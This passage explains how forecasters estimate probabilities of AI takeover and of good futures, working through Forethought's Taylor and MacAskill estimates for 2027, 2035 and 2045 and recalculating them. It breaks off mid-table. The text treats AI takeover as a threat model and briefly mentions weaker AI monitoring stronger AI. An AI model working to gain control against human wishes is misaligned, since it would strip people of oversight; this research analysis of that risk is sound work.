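# Expert probabilities of avoiding AI catastrophe and reaching good values under different AI timelines: how they are made, revised and combined

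## What the probabilities measure and how they enter an expected-value model

Researchers and forecasters estimate how likely advanced AI is to lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The scenario that gets the most attention is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. People often ask for a single figure, "p(doom)", and the answers vary widely. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.001 and a group of concerned participants put it at 0.25.

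Some researchers have split the single figure into separate questions. They ask how good the future is likely to be if humanity avoids takeover, and whether the people who then hold power will have values that lead to a good future once they have thought them through. They also ask whether the answers change if advanced AI comes in 2027 rather than 2035 or 2045. AI timelines are the dates at which a stated level of AI arrives. Depending on the exercise, that level may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, or fully automated AI research and development, where AI systems do all the work of building better AI.

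Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill answered these questions in a table in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. They wanted to help people decide which arrival date to prepare for when putting money or working years into making AI go well. That decision requires probabilities and a way to weigh them against what is at stake.

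### Degrees of belief

The probabilities in these exercises are subjective. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly one person expects something, given what that person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes this concept from the support that evidence lends to a claim and from physical chance, such as the chance that a particular radium atom decays within 10,000 years.

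Philosophers have long defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would as readily buy as sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose she gives 0.3 to "AGI arrives before 2035" and 0.8 to "AGI arrives later or never". A bookmaker can sell her both bets for 1.10 in total. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens. Her probabilities are incoherent because they expose her to a sure loss. To avoid such losses, they must obey the ordinary rules of probability, which require these two to add up to 1.

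Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person passes it whether they say 0.01 and 0.99 or 0.99 and 0.01.

The betting interpretation of probability is also harder to apply when the event is the end of the world, because the winner would probably have no use for the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair for such a bet, whether or not anyone places it.

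### No frequency to copy

A simple way to estimate the probability of many events is to count how often they have happened. An insurer who finds that 3 in 100 drivers of a certain kind crash each year can use 0.03 as the probability that another such driver will crash in a given year.

Advanced AI will arrive at most once, so there is no set of outcomes to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the general difficulty the problem of the single case. A coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin never tossed has no frequency of heads. The mathematician Richard von Mises concluded that probabilities of single events are meaningless. On the subjective reading they do have meaning, but they can't be checked against an observed frequency.

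One way to estimate a probability is to count how often similar events have happened, but the result depends on which events count as similar. A man's chance of reaching 80 differs depending on whether he is grouped with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, even if he belongs to all three groups. Freitas Groff (2023) applied this method to AI in what he describes as a rough exercise. His reference classes gave starting probabilities from 5% to 60% that AGI comes to control the resources humans now hold. These figures are high enough to count against dismissing the danger as fantasy, but the range is too wide to settle on a number, so choosing one within it still requires judgment.

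It is also not easy to find out whose judgment is good. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability happen, and checking this takes a long list of settled questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AI experts necessarily lack such a record for AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, concluding that governments should not rely on these numbers.

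A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those three sides, the probability of a star is 1/3. But across all six sides, only one is known to have a star and two are known to be blank, so the probability could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. That range comes from ignorance of the other three sides, and Lohn thinks ignorance contributes much more than randomness to the uncertainty about AI risk. Two people may both give catastrophe a probability of 0.25 because they weigh the evidence for and against it one to three. One assigns 0.25 to the evidence for, 0.75 to the evidence against and nothing to ignorance, while the other assigns 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Their probabilities have the same effect in an expected-value calculation, even though the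 second person should be much more willing to change theirs when new evidence appears.

### Conditional probability and two rules

Nearly every number in this field is a conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A|B), is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 3/6, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3.

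"The probability of avoiding takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027" reflects what the world is probably like if that happens. It does not measure the effect of causing or preventing automation by that date. According to Forethought, the two can differ because if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, advanced AI both arrives later and improves more slowly after it arrives. Some of the extra safety that people associate with late arrival may therefore come from this underlying difficulty. A government that delayed an easily built technology by ten years would gain ten years to prepare, but it would not make the technology any harder to improve.

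The first rule, the chain rule, gives the probability that several things all happen. Multiply the probabilities of the steps, with each one conditional on the steps before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

People who estimate a chain of AI outcomes have to imagine, at every step, a world in which all the earlier steps went well, and ask what else is probably true of it. A hiker who wants a bed in a mountain hut faces the same task. She has a 0.8 chance of catching the last bus, a 0.9 chance of arriving before the hut closes if she catches it, and a 0.5 chance of finding a free bed if she arrives in time. Her chance of sleeping in the hut is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. If she replaced the last number with the share of all nights on which the hut has a free bed, say 0.4, she would get 0.288. That is too low, because storms both delay the bus and fill the hut with stranded walkers,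 so a bed is more likely to be free on nights when the bus is on time.

The second rule, the law of total probability, joins up scenarios of which exactly one will come true. Weight the risk in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, and add. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.2 to early arrival of advanced AI, 0.5 to a middling date and 0.3 to late or no arrival, and thinks the risk of takeover is 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. Her overall risk is

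0.2 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.19

If a year of fast progress then moves her scenario weights to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total rises to 0.23. She has not changed her mind about how dangerous AI would be at any given date, but someone who hears only the two totals cannot know that.

### Surviving and doing well

The future can still go badly without an AI takeover. For example, fewer than twenty people might use AI to seize almost all of the world's resources. Forethought doesn't count this as AI takeover, because humans are still in charge, but such a seizure would make a very good future unlikely. The probability of avoiding takeover and the value of the future afterwards therefore need separate estimates, and an effort can improve one without changing the other.

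Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S ("Surviving") is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value, and F ("Flourishing") is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 to the expected value, while raising F by one point adds 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, eight times as much. An extra point is therefore worth more on whichever factor is lower, though this calculation leaves out how hard a point of either is to gain.

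Papers divide outcomes between the two factors differently. In the S × F model, an engineered pandemic that destroys nearly all future value is a failure of survival. In Taylor and MacAskill's table, the first factor covers only AI takeover, so the same pandemic lowers the value of the future given no takeover. Two estimates of the "value of the future" are therefore directly comparable only if they exclude the same disasters.

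### The formula and its two terms

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To compare timelines, Taylor and MacAskill set the value of the future after an AI takeover at 0 and the value of the best achievable future at 1. For simplicity, they assume that nobody can change how good or bad things are after a takeover. If P is the probability of avoiding takeover and K is the value of the future given no takeover, the expected value of the future is P × K, because takeover has a value of 0.

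An effort may change both. Write Pb and Kb for the baseline without it and Px and Kx for the values with it. The gain is PxKx − PbKb. Subtracting PxKb and adding it back splits this into two parts, and the result is the formula in the notes to the newsletter edition of the paper, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*:

change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb), for a given timeline

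The first term, the takeover impact, is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would have been anyway. The second, the trajectory impact, is the improvement in that future multiplied by the chance of reaching it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an effort raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 0.70 to 0.72 and the value of the future given no takeover from 0.20 to 0.21. The takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0040 and the trajectory impact is 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072, for a total of 0.0112. Subtracting the expected value without the effort from the expected value with it gives the same total: 0.72 × 0.21 − 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.1512 − 0.1400 = 0.0112.

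Because of the first term, the quality of the future matters even to people who work only on preventing takeover. Suppose Kb is 0.20 if AI arrives early and 0.30 if it arrives later. Reducing risk by two percentage points in the later case is then worth 0.006, the same as reducing it by three points in the early case. Taylor and MacAskill made their estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 to compare the value of risk reduction across timelines in this way.

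The formula gives what Forethought calls leverage, which is the good an effort does if a particular timeline occurs. Multiplying leverage by the probability of that timeline gives the effort's contribution to expected value. An effort with leverage of 0.0112 in a scenario with probability 0.2 contributes 0.0022, while one with leverage of 0.0060 in a scenario with probability 0.5 contributes 0.0030, so the second is the better choice despite its lower leverage.

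Treating P and K as independent can overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Flourishing is 19% in the well-run world and 1% in the badly run one, while the risk of catastrophe is 2% and 38%. The averages are 10% flourishing and 20% risk. But if an effort averted a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was the badly run one, so the future it saved has an expected value of 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average.

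In the formula, the same numbers give a Kb of about 0.12 among worlds that survive anyway. An effort that removes a twentieth of the risk in both kinds of world raises P from 0.80 to 0.81, which gives a takeover impact of about 0.0012. Most of the extra survivors are badly run worlds, however, so K falls slightly, and the negative second term cancels more than four fifths of the first. The formula still holds, but calculating only the first term and assuming that K stays constant overstates the gain.

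### Getting people to state the numbers

Getting a person to state a probability is called elicitation, and there are four common ways to do it. In a one-off survey, many experts answer the same questions once. The wording matters a lot in these surveys. Sarma and colleagues cite one whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. In a written decomposition, one or two people split an outcome into steps, estimate a probability for each with reasons, and multiply the probabilities. In a tournament, forecasters answer a common set of questions and compete for accuracy, often after arguing with one another. In rounds with feedback, such as the well-known Delphi method, participants answer, see what the others said and why, and then answer again. Unless the participants agree, anyone who wants a single figure from a group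 must choose a rule for pooling the answers.

Taylor and MacAskill used written decomposition, each filling in a separate column. Readers can see which numbers were multiplied, but not necessarily how the author arrived at them. Taylor described three of her four sets of estimates as "illegible guesses", meaning that she had thought about the considerations she listed but had not written out the steps from them to the percentages.

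## Taylor and MacAskill's estimates for AI arriving in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Taylor and MacAskill were responding to a common argument that time and money should do more good if spent preparing for the earliest plausible AI, because few people are preparing for that case and AI takeover is more likely if AI comes soon. This argument considers only how much risk an effort can remove. Taylor and MacAskill thought people had neglected how good the future would be if humanity avoided takeover, which may also depend on when AI arrives.

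Forethought labels the piece a rough research note and warns that it has less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The probabilities are in an appendix, and Taylor and MacAskill think many of the simplifying assumptions behind them are too strong. Neither presents a forecasting record to support the numbers. Taylor studied mathematics and computer science and spent three years at the Center on Long-term Risk, another research organisation, before joining Forethought, according to her staff page, *Mia Taylor*.

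### The three scenarios

Taylor and MacAskill imagine fully automated AI research and development arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They ask what the world would be like in each case, setting aside how likely each date is.

Once AI systems do all the work of improving AI, each improvement can speed up the next. Researchers call the resulting growth an intelligence explosion and its speed the speed of takeoff. In the 2027 scenario, takeoff is fast because most of the gains come from better software, which doesn't require new factories. One of today's leading American companies very likely builds the technology. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one government or company gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

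If AI arrived in 2027, the world would have had little time to prepare. Few companies outside the software industry would use much AI, and governments wouldn't use much either. The United States would have no large public AI safety research programme, and no binding international agreement would cover the most powerful systems. People who work on AI safety would be fairly rich from their investments in AI companies, but they probably couldn't spend most of the money effectively before it was too late.

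Conditions in 2035 are less certain. The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of leading instead, especially if it learns to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Other companies, or a government project, may have overtaken the current leaders. Society would have lived for about a decade with AI at least as capable as the systems of early 2026, and seen some of its consequences, such as faster science, more propaganda and a greater danger from biological weapons. Takeoff would probably be slower than if AI arrived in 2027.

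In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI has long been part of ordinary economic life. Takeoff is probably slowest in this scenario. People might have a long time to use large numbers of human-level AI workers, still under human control, to work on the dangers ahead.

Taylor and MacAskill expect a later intelligence explosion to be slower, partly because of how AI can improve itself. It can do so through better software, better chip designs or more chips. Software is the fastest route, and AI will probably automate it early. A late explosion is therefore more likely to depend on chip factories, which take longer to build.

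If growth depends on factories, the country that can expand its industry fastest has an advantage, and Forethought thinks that country may be China. On the day the note came out, Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*, released an episode in which MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth.

A later date has both benefits and drawbacks. Slow takeoff gives institutions more warning of each problem and more AI labour to help solve it. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 also allows eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as science and philosophy than arrival in 2027. But authoritarian governments would probably control more of the future, and humanity would spend more years in a dangerous period when AI can help someone make a plague but can't yet protect everyone from it. If the yearly risk of catastrophe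 in that period is steady, each extra year adds to the total risk.

### What has to go right

To turn this into a number, Taylor and MacAskill assume that almost all of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, one that achieves almost all the value possible. Their calculation therefore assigns zero value to a peaceful and prosperous world that falls well short of the best, as it does to a takeover. They then name four conditions that must be met over roughly the next century to reach a near-best future.

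- **No extreme concentration of power.** Fewer than 20 people do not end up in control of approximately all of the world's resources, for example through a coup with the help of AI.
- **No other catastrophe.** No disaster other than a takeover kills everyone or disrupts civilisation badly enough to make the far future worse. An engineered pandemic counts, as does a war between great powers over AI. So does a disaster that leaves billions alive but weakens democracy or makes people's values narrower.
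- **Good-enough values.** Enough people in the world after AGI have starting values that would converge on near-best ones after a good process of reflection. This condition fails if the people in charge are selfish, malevolent or indifferent to the good of others.
- **No reflective or aggregation failure.** People with good starting values also have to reflect well and to get along with people whose values differ.

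The last condition combines two problems, reflection and aggregation. Reflection can fail because people lock in their values too early, because someone suppresses an important true idea, or because persuasive ideas corrupt people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. Aggregation fails when groups with different values can't make the trades that would give each of them most of what it wants. A group might use threats, or a majority might ban something that a minority values above everything else. Some values also conflict over resources. If two groups want as much matter as possible turned into different things, and each sees twice as much as twice as good, no use of that matter will nearly satisfy both.

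Each probability is conditional on no AI takeover and on the conditions above it in the list.

A fifth factor is the probability that a world meeting all four conditions reaches a near-best future. Taylor and MacAskill had no strong opinion on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 for every timeline. If the true figure were 0.5 for all three, every total would halve, but the ratios between them would stay the same.

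### The table

These are both authors' estimates in full.

| Condition, given no AI takeover and the rows above | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values empowered | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
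| No reflective or aggregation failure | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Near-best future (assumed) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the future given no takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. Taylor's column for 2035 illustrates this if we imagine 1,000 futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of that year and no AI takeover follows.

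- 80% of them avoid extreme concentration of power, which leaves 800.
- 96% of those avoid other catastrophes, which leaves 768.
- 65% of those empower people with good-enough values, which leaves about 499.
- 55% of those avoid a reflective or aggregation failure, which leaves about 275.

The fifth factor is 1, so it removes none, and about 275 in 1,000 reach a near-best future (0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 × 1 = 0.27). The table's two totals for 2045 don't match their inputs. Taylor's four figures multiply to about 0.16, but the table gives 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to about 0.042, but the table gives 0.043.

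Most of the losses in Taylor's estimates come from the bottom half of the table. For 2035, concentration of power and other catastrophes remove 232 of the 1,000 futures, while poor values and failures of reflection or aggregation remove 493. The bottom half accounts for an even larger share of MacAskill's losses. He gives good-enough values a probability of only 19.5% for 2035, compared with Taylor's 65%, and this difference accounts for most of the fourfold gap between their totals.

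### Concentration of power

Taylor built her first row from estimates of the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, and the chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. For AI arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045, she puts the chance of an advantage at 85%, 55% and 35% for the United States, and at 10%, 30% and 50% for China. If the United States dominates, she puts the risk of a coup at 22%, 10% and 7%. She has the risk falling with later dates because slower takeoff gives some protection and the world has had longer to prepare. If China dominates, she puts the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% whatever the date.

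For 2027, then, the probability of extreme concentration is

0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.187 + 0.050 = 0.237

This leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it, the figure in the table. For 2035, the American part falls to 0.055 and the Chinese part rises to 0.150, leaving about 80%. For 2045, the parts are about 0.025 and 0.250, leaving just under 73%, slightly less than the 75% she reports.

By these sums, 2035 does best in her first row because the danger of an American coup has mostly passed by then and the danger of Chinese dominance is still below its 2045 level. A coup accounts for about four fifths of the total danger in 2027, and Chinese dominance accounts for nine tenths of it in 2045.

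MacAskill works in a similar way. He puts the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage at 90%, 75% and 60%, and the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI, rather than China, at 95%, 80% and 50%. He too puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% in China, and at 10–20% in the United States depending on the year. He doesn't say which American figure goes with which year, but 10% reproduces his result for 2035:

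0.75 × (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.135, which leaves 86.5%

Taylor and MacAskill differ most on what happens if AI arrives in 2045. Taylor's figures imply an 85% chance that one of the two countries dominates, compared with 60% for MacAskill. MacAskill therefore gives China a 30% chance of a decisive advantage, while Taylor gives it 50%.

Neither Taylor nor MacAskill explains the 50% risk of extreme concentration under Chinese dominance, though it strongly affects the estimates for the later dates. If Taylor had used 25%, the same calculation would give about 79% for 2027 and 85% for 2045, making the latest date better than the earliest in this row. She does show her working, so readers who disagree about China can substitute another number and see what changes.

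### The guesses

The next three rows are harder to examine, and they contain the numbers that Taylor called illegible guesses.

The catastrophe row matters least. Taylor is thinking of war and biological weapons, and she sees reasons why a later arrival could raise or lower the risk. Later dates allow more time for policies and technology that protect against biological weapons, but they also spread dangerous knowledge, so more people could make a superweapon, and for longer. A very sudden takeoff might give one side a decisive lead before the other noticed any reason to fight, and a very slow one would leave time for treaties, so the danger of war might be greatest at speeds in between. A late arrival also leaves more years in which great powers could fight before the explosion begins. Her probability of avoiding such a catastrophe falls by one point with each later date, from 97% to 95%.

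In this row, MacAskill estimated a slightly different quantity, the share of expected value lost to catastrophes, which he puts at around 3%. Half of that loss comes from extinction and half from catastrophes that people survive, which might leave civilisation on a worse path or force the survivors to go through the same dangerous period again. He thinks the loss is larger if AI arrives later, because the dangerous period lasts longer, and he notes that the row has little effect on the result.

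Taylor feels that decision-makers will probably have somewhat better values at later dates. This lowers her 2027 estimate for good-enough values only a little, because the estimate assumes the world has already avoided a takeover and a coup, which is some evidence that the people in charge are decent. She also thinks that if AI arrives early, people are particularly likely to hastily lock in values that are not quite right.

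Power can also be very concentrated without meeting the table's definition. If 100 people controlled everything, they would exceed the table's threshold of 20, but the future would still depend on what they happened to want. Taylor thinks this kind of concentration is somewhat more likely if AI arrives in 2027, because takeoff would be rapid, or in 2045, because China would be more likely to dominate. This gives her another reason to put 2035 highest.

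MacAskill also worries about small groups, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them have sufficiently good starting values. He thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to gain power if China gets a decisive advantage. He also gives some weight to the possibility that only people already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism have good enough values. Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they do for everyone, counting each person's good equally. He thinks people sympathetic to this view are most likely to hold power in the 2035 scenario, then in 2027 and least in 2045. His estimates follow the same order, at 19.5% for 2035, 16.0% for 2027 and 13.7% for 2045.

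Taylor and MacAskill both think an open society helps with reflection and aggregation, because good ideas are more likely to win there. Taylor thinks liberal democracy is most likely to survive on the 2035 timeline. She worries more about 2045 because she fears "meme wars", in which AI helps people spread ideas that change others' values against their better judgment.

She also makes a selection argument that favours early dates. Avoiding a coup and other catastrophes is harder if takeoff is fast, so a society that manages it has shown more competence than one that does so in a slow takeoff. The societies that reach this row in the 2027 scenario are therefore rarer but probably more capable on average. Taylor gives them 50%, against 40% for 2045.

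MacAskill ranks those two dates in the opposite order, giving 34.5% for 2027 and 40.1% for 2045. He got from Taylor the idea that meme wars might be so rough that only a state with firm control over information could keep its people from adopting destructive ideas. That would favour worlds in which China dominates. He says he is "particularly un-confident about this one".

Taylor and MacAskill both rank 2035 first, but they didn't reach that ranking independently. They worked on the note together, MacAskill took at least one argument from Taylor, and both used 50% for the danger of Chinese dominance.

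Most of the lead that 2035 has over 2027 comes from Taylor's guesses about values and reflection rather than from the estimates she worked out in steps. Her first row improves by about a twentieth between those dates, from 76% to 80%, while her total improves by nearly a third. Taylor and MacAskill name extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future looks worse on short timelines. Much of that effect must therefore come through the less extreme kinds of concentration that Taylor weighed in her guess about values.

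### Who should prepare for which date

The totals can be used to calculate how much more a researcher must reduce takeover risk on a timeline with a worse future to do as much good. On Taylor's figures, a future that avoids takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much if AI arrives in 2035 as in 2027, and on MacAskill's it is worth 0.068/0.044 = 1.54 times as much. If a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, she would do more good by preparing for 2027 only if she could lower it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures or 1.5 on MacAskill's. To do more good by preparing for 2045 than for 2035, she would need to lower the risk by 58% to 93% more, though both percentages rely on the 2045 totals that don't match their inputs.

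Forethought thinks that preparing for AI arriving in 2027 is probably worthwhile for people who already know the field well and can start work now. The risk is higher on short timelines, so there is more to reduce. Fewer governments and charities will have begun to work on the problem, so each person makes more difference. Skilled people will be scarce if AI arrives by 2027, because nobody can train and organise many new ones in time.

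For funders, Taylor and MacAskill favour dates closer to 2035. They doubt that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. With more time, funders can start organisations and train researchers, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for human-level AI workers to do safety research. Once one AI can do a job, an employer can run many equally skilled copies of it without having to recruit.

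Waiting also allows resources to grow. Taylor and MacAskill base their growth rate on effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. They estimate that it has grown by 10–25% a year. A community growing from 2027 would be about twice as large by 2035 at 10% a year, and about six times as large at 25%. They admit that such a movement could also die out or drift from its aims.

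The note contains no estimates of how much risk anyone could remove, or of the probability of takeover for any of the three dates. Its table covers only the value of the future after humanity avoids takeover. So although the thresholds of 29% and 54% are calculated, the view that researchers exceed them and funders do not is a judgment.

A post on the blog Multiplier, which was not a reply to Taylor and MacAskill, does put numbers on the advantage of early dates. The author gives an effort three times as much weight if the important decisions about AI come before 2029 as if they come between 2029 and 2036, and one third as much if they come after 2036. He credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the main arguments, that fewer people will be working on the problem in an early scenario and that they can target their work better because they probably know which companies and political leaders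 will matter.

If the factor of three measures how much more risk a person can remove, it exceeds both 1.29 and 1.54, and preparing for 2027 would be the better choice even though the resulting future is worse. But the Multiplier post says its weights may be "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and they don't account for differences in the quality of the future.

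The recommendation changes again for people who want to improve the future that follows if humanity avoids AI takeover, for example by preventing coups or helping the public reason better. Their work helps only if takeover doesn't happen, so they should prefer dates at which takeover is less likely. Taylor and MacAskill think it is less likely at later dates because more people will have worked on safety, the world will know more, and slower takeoff will make it easier to use trusted, weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

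The best reason Taylor and MacAskill see for favoring earlier arrival is that current AI may be unusually safe. Companies train it first on human writing, from which it learns a great deal about human values. A later kind of AI that learned from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to steer, and companies are more likely to have switched to another kind if AI arrives late.

Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether people can improve the future more if AI arrives early or late. Researchers will understand the problems better by 2045, but many people who worry about AI now work for or with the leading companies, and they would probably lose that influence if a government took over the projects or China took the lead. Because this question is unresolved, Taylor and MacAskill rely on the better odds of avoiding takeover and tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus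 on AI arriving around 2045. They don't use the estimates in the table to reach this recommendation.

The date also affects which projects someone who accepts these recommendations should choose. Investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense if AI arrives soon, before a crash or a competitor removes their lead. Outreach to school pupils makes more sense if AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, and so does supporting candidates for junior political offices who might hold senior ones by then. Taylor and MacAskill add that some work for the later dates has to begin now, because ten years of it can't be done just before AI arrives.

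### How the exercise changed their minds

Before they made the estimates, Taylor and MacAskill thought the future would probably be better on longer timelines, because worlds with early AI seemed so chaotic. Writing the table persuaded them that this was far from obvious. They say the consideration they had most underrated was that China becomes more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage as time passes.

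They weren't confident in the new ranking, either. They write that a slightly different model, or estimating the same quantities on a different day, could easily have put short timelines first. They therefore consider the main lesson conceptual: whichever date is best, people who compare timelines should take into account how good the future would be if humanity avoids takeover.

Their doubt affects researchers and funders differently. If 2027 ranked first, researchers would have an even stronger reason to prepare for it. Funders would have a weaker case for preferring 2035, because it would depend entirely on how much more good their money could do with the extra time.

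In the note, Taylor and MacAskill say which way they changed their minds but not by how much, and they published only their final figures. They may have started with 2045 slightly or far ahead, and they may have revised one row or all of them. They also don't say how much their estimates would vary from day to day, which they could have measured by filling in the table again a few weeks later without looking at the first version. The recording on Forethought's podcast is an AI narration of the note, with no discussion by Taylor or MacAskill.

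Delaney, whom Taylor and MacAskill thank for comments on drafts, has since published his own view in *What timelines to act on*. He cites their note and gives its main idea as one of his reasons to focus on longer timelines, which is that the best futures may hold most of the expected value and more time to prepare may make them easier to reach. He also repeats the objection that China may be more likely to lead if AI arrives later.

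But he finds the reasons to focus on shorter timelines a bit stronger. Comparing one date with another can miss some of these reasons, because they depend on how plans work across several dates. For example, people who prepare for early AI can change their plans if it doesn't come early, but people who prepare for late AI won't have time to change theirs if it does. Taylor and MacAskill partly accept this, since they expect research aimed at short timelines to build a community that could later work on other problems.

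Delaney suggests that people focus on roughly the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic and says people at AI companies should focus on earlier dates and school pupils on later ones. He doesn't put a number on how good the future would be for any arrival date, so readers can't tell whether he would change anything in the table or just gives it less weight.

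## Checking the 2027, 2035 and 2045 estimates

Taylor and MacAskill published a figure for every row of their table, so anyone can redo the multiplication and test how wrong the guesses would have to be for 2035 not to rank first. The results below are recalculated from those figures, and Forethought did not publish them.

### The totals for 2045

If Taylor's four rows for 2045 are right, her total should be 0.157 rather than 0.14. A future without takeover would then be worth 1.75 times as much (0.275/0.157) if AI arrives in 2035 as it would if AI arrives in 2045, rather than the 1.93 times that Forethought calculated.

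Rounding doesn't explain the gap if Taylor rounded to whole percentage points, as figures like 76% and 57% suggest. Even if all four of her unrounded figures were half a point lower than the published ones, the product would be 0.152. Using 73% for the first row, as her estimates for the United States and China imply, also lowers the product only to 0.152. The total would be 0.14 if she had used 50% for good-enough values, or 35% for avoiding a reflective or aggregation failure. She may have changed one of those guesses after calculating the total, or someone may have made a mistake.

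MacAskill's mismatch, 0.042 against 0.043, is smaller, and a copying error could explain it. In the first row he has exactly 80.1% for both 2027 and 2045. But suppose he put the risk of extreme concentration in the United States at 10% for 2045, the figure that reproduces his result for 2035. His other estimates for 2045 would then give

1 − 0.60 × (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50) = 0.82

With 82% in the first row, his total is 0.0430, which matches the table. The 82% is only a guess, since 80.1% also fits his stated inputs if he put the American risk at about 16%.

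Forethought's newsletter edition repeats the ratios for 2045 without a correction. The error doesn't change which date ranks first, but it exaggerates 2035's lead. Calculated from the rows, the extra reduction in takeover risk needed to make 2045 the better choice is 62% to 75%, not 58% to 93%, so Taylor and MacAskill agree more closely on this comparison than they appear to in the note.

The gap between 2027 and 2045 also shrinks for Taylor. Based on her published totals, a future without takeover is worth 1.5 times as much if AI arrives in 2027 as it is if AI arrives in 2045. Based on her rows, the ratio is 1.34. For MacAskill the ratio is only 1.04, so the two dates are nearly equal.

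### Why they agree on the order but not the value

Taylor's total for 2035 is about four times MacAskill's. Each total is a product, which means the gap between them is also a product, with one ratio for each row:

0.925 × 0.990 × 3.333 × 1.322 = 4.03

The third ratio, 3.333, comes from the row for good-enough values. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can use them to divide the gap among the rows. The natural logarithm of 4.03 is 1.395 and that of 3.333 is 1.204, so this row accounts for 86% of the gap. The last row adds another 20%. The first two rows together subtract 6%, because MacAskill is slightly more optimistic than Taylor about concentration of power and other catastrophes. If he adopted her 65% for good-enough values and changed nothing else, his total would rise to 0.227.

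The disagreement about values has little effect on the ranking of the dates because Taylor's probability of good-enough values is higher than MacAskill's by a similar factor for each date: 3.6 times for 2027, 3.3 times for 2035 and 4.0 times for 2045. The ratios between dates are therefore roughly the same for both. We'd expect this if MacAskill simply has a stricter idea of which values are good enough, since a stricter standard lowers the probability whenever AI arrives.

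The level still matters for choosing between preventing takeover and improving the future that follows. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario adds about 0.0027 to the expected value of the future on Taylor's figures, but only 0.0007 on MacAskill's. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising the value of the future given no takeover by 0.01 adds 0.008 on either author's figures. Matching that gain by preventing takeover would require lowering the risk by about 3 points on Taylor's figures and about 12 on MacAskill's. But an improvement of 0.01 may be harder to achieve from MacAskill's lower starting point, so these numbers aren't enough to determine which work is better.

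### Which rows put 2035 ahead

The same method shows where 2035's lead comes from. Each cell in this table is the 2035 probability divided by the probability for the other date, so a number above 1 means the 2035 probability is higher.

| Row | Taylor, 2035 against 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 against 2027 | Taylor, 2035 against 2045 | MacAskill, 2035 against 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
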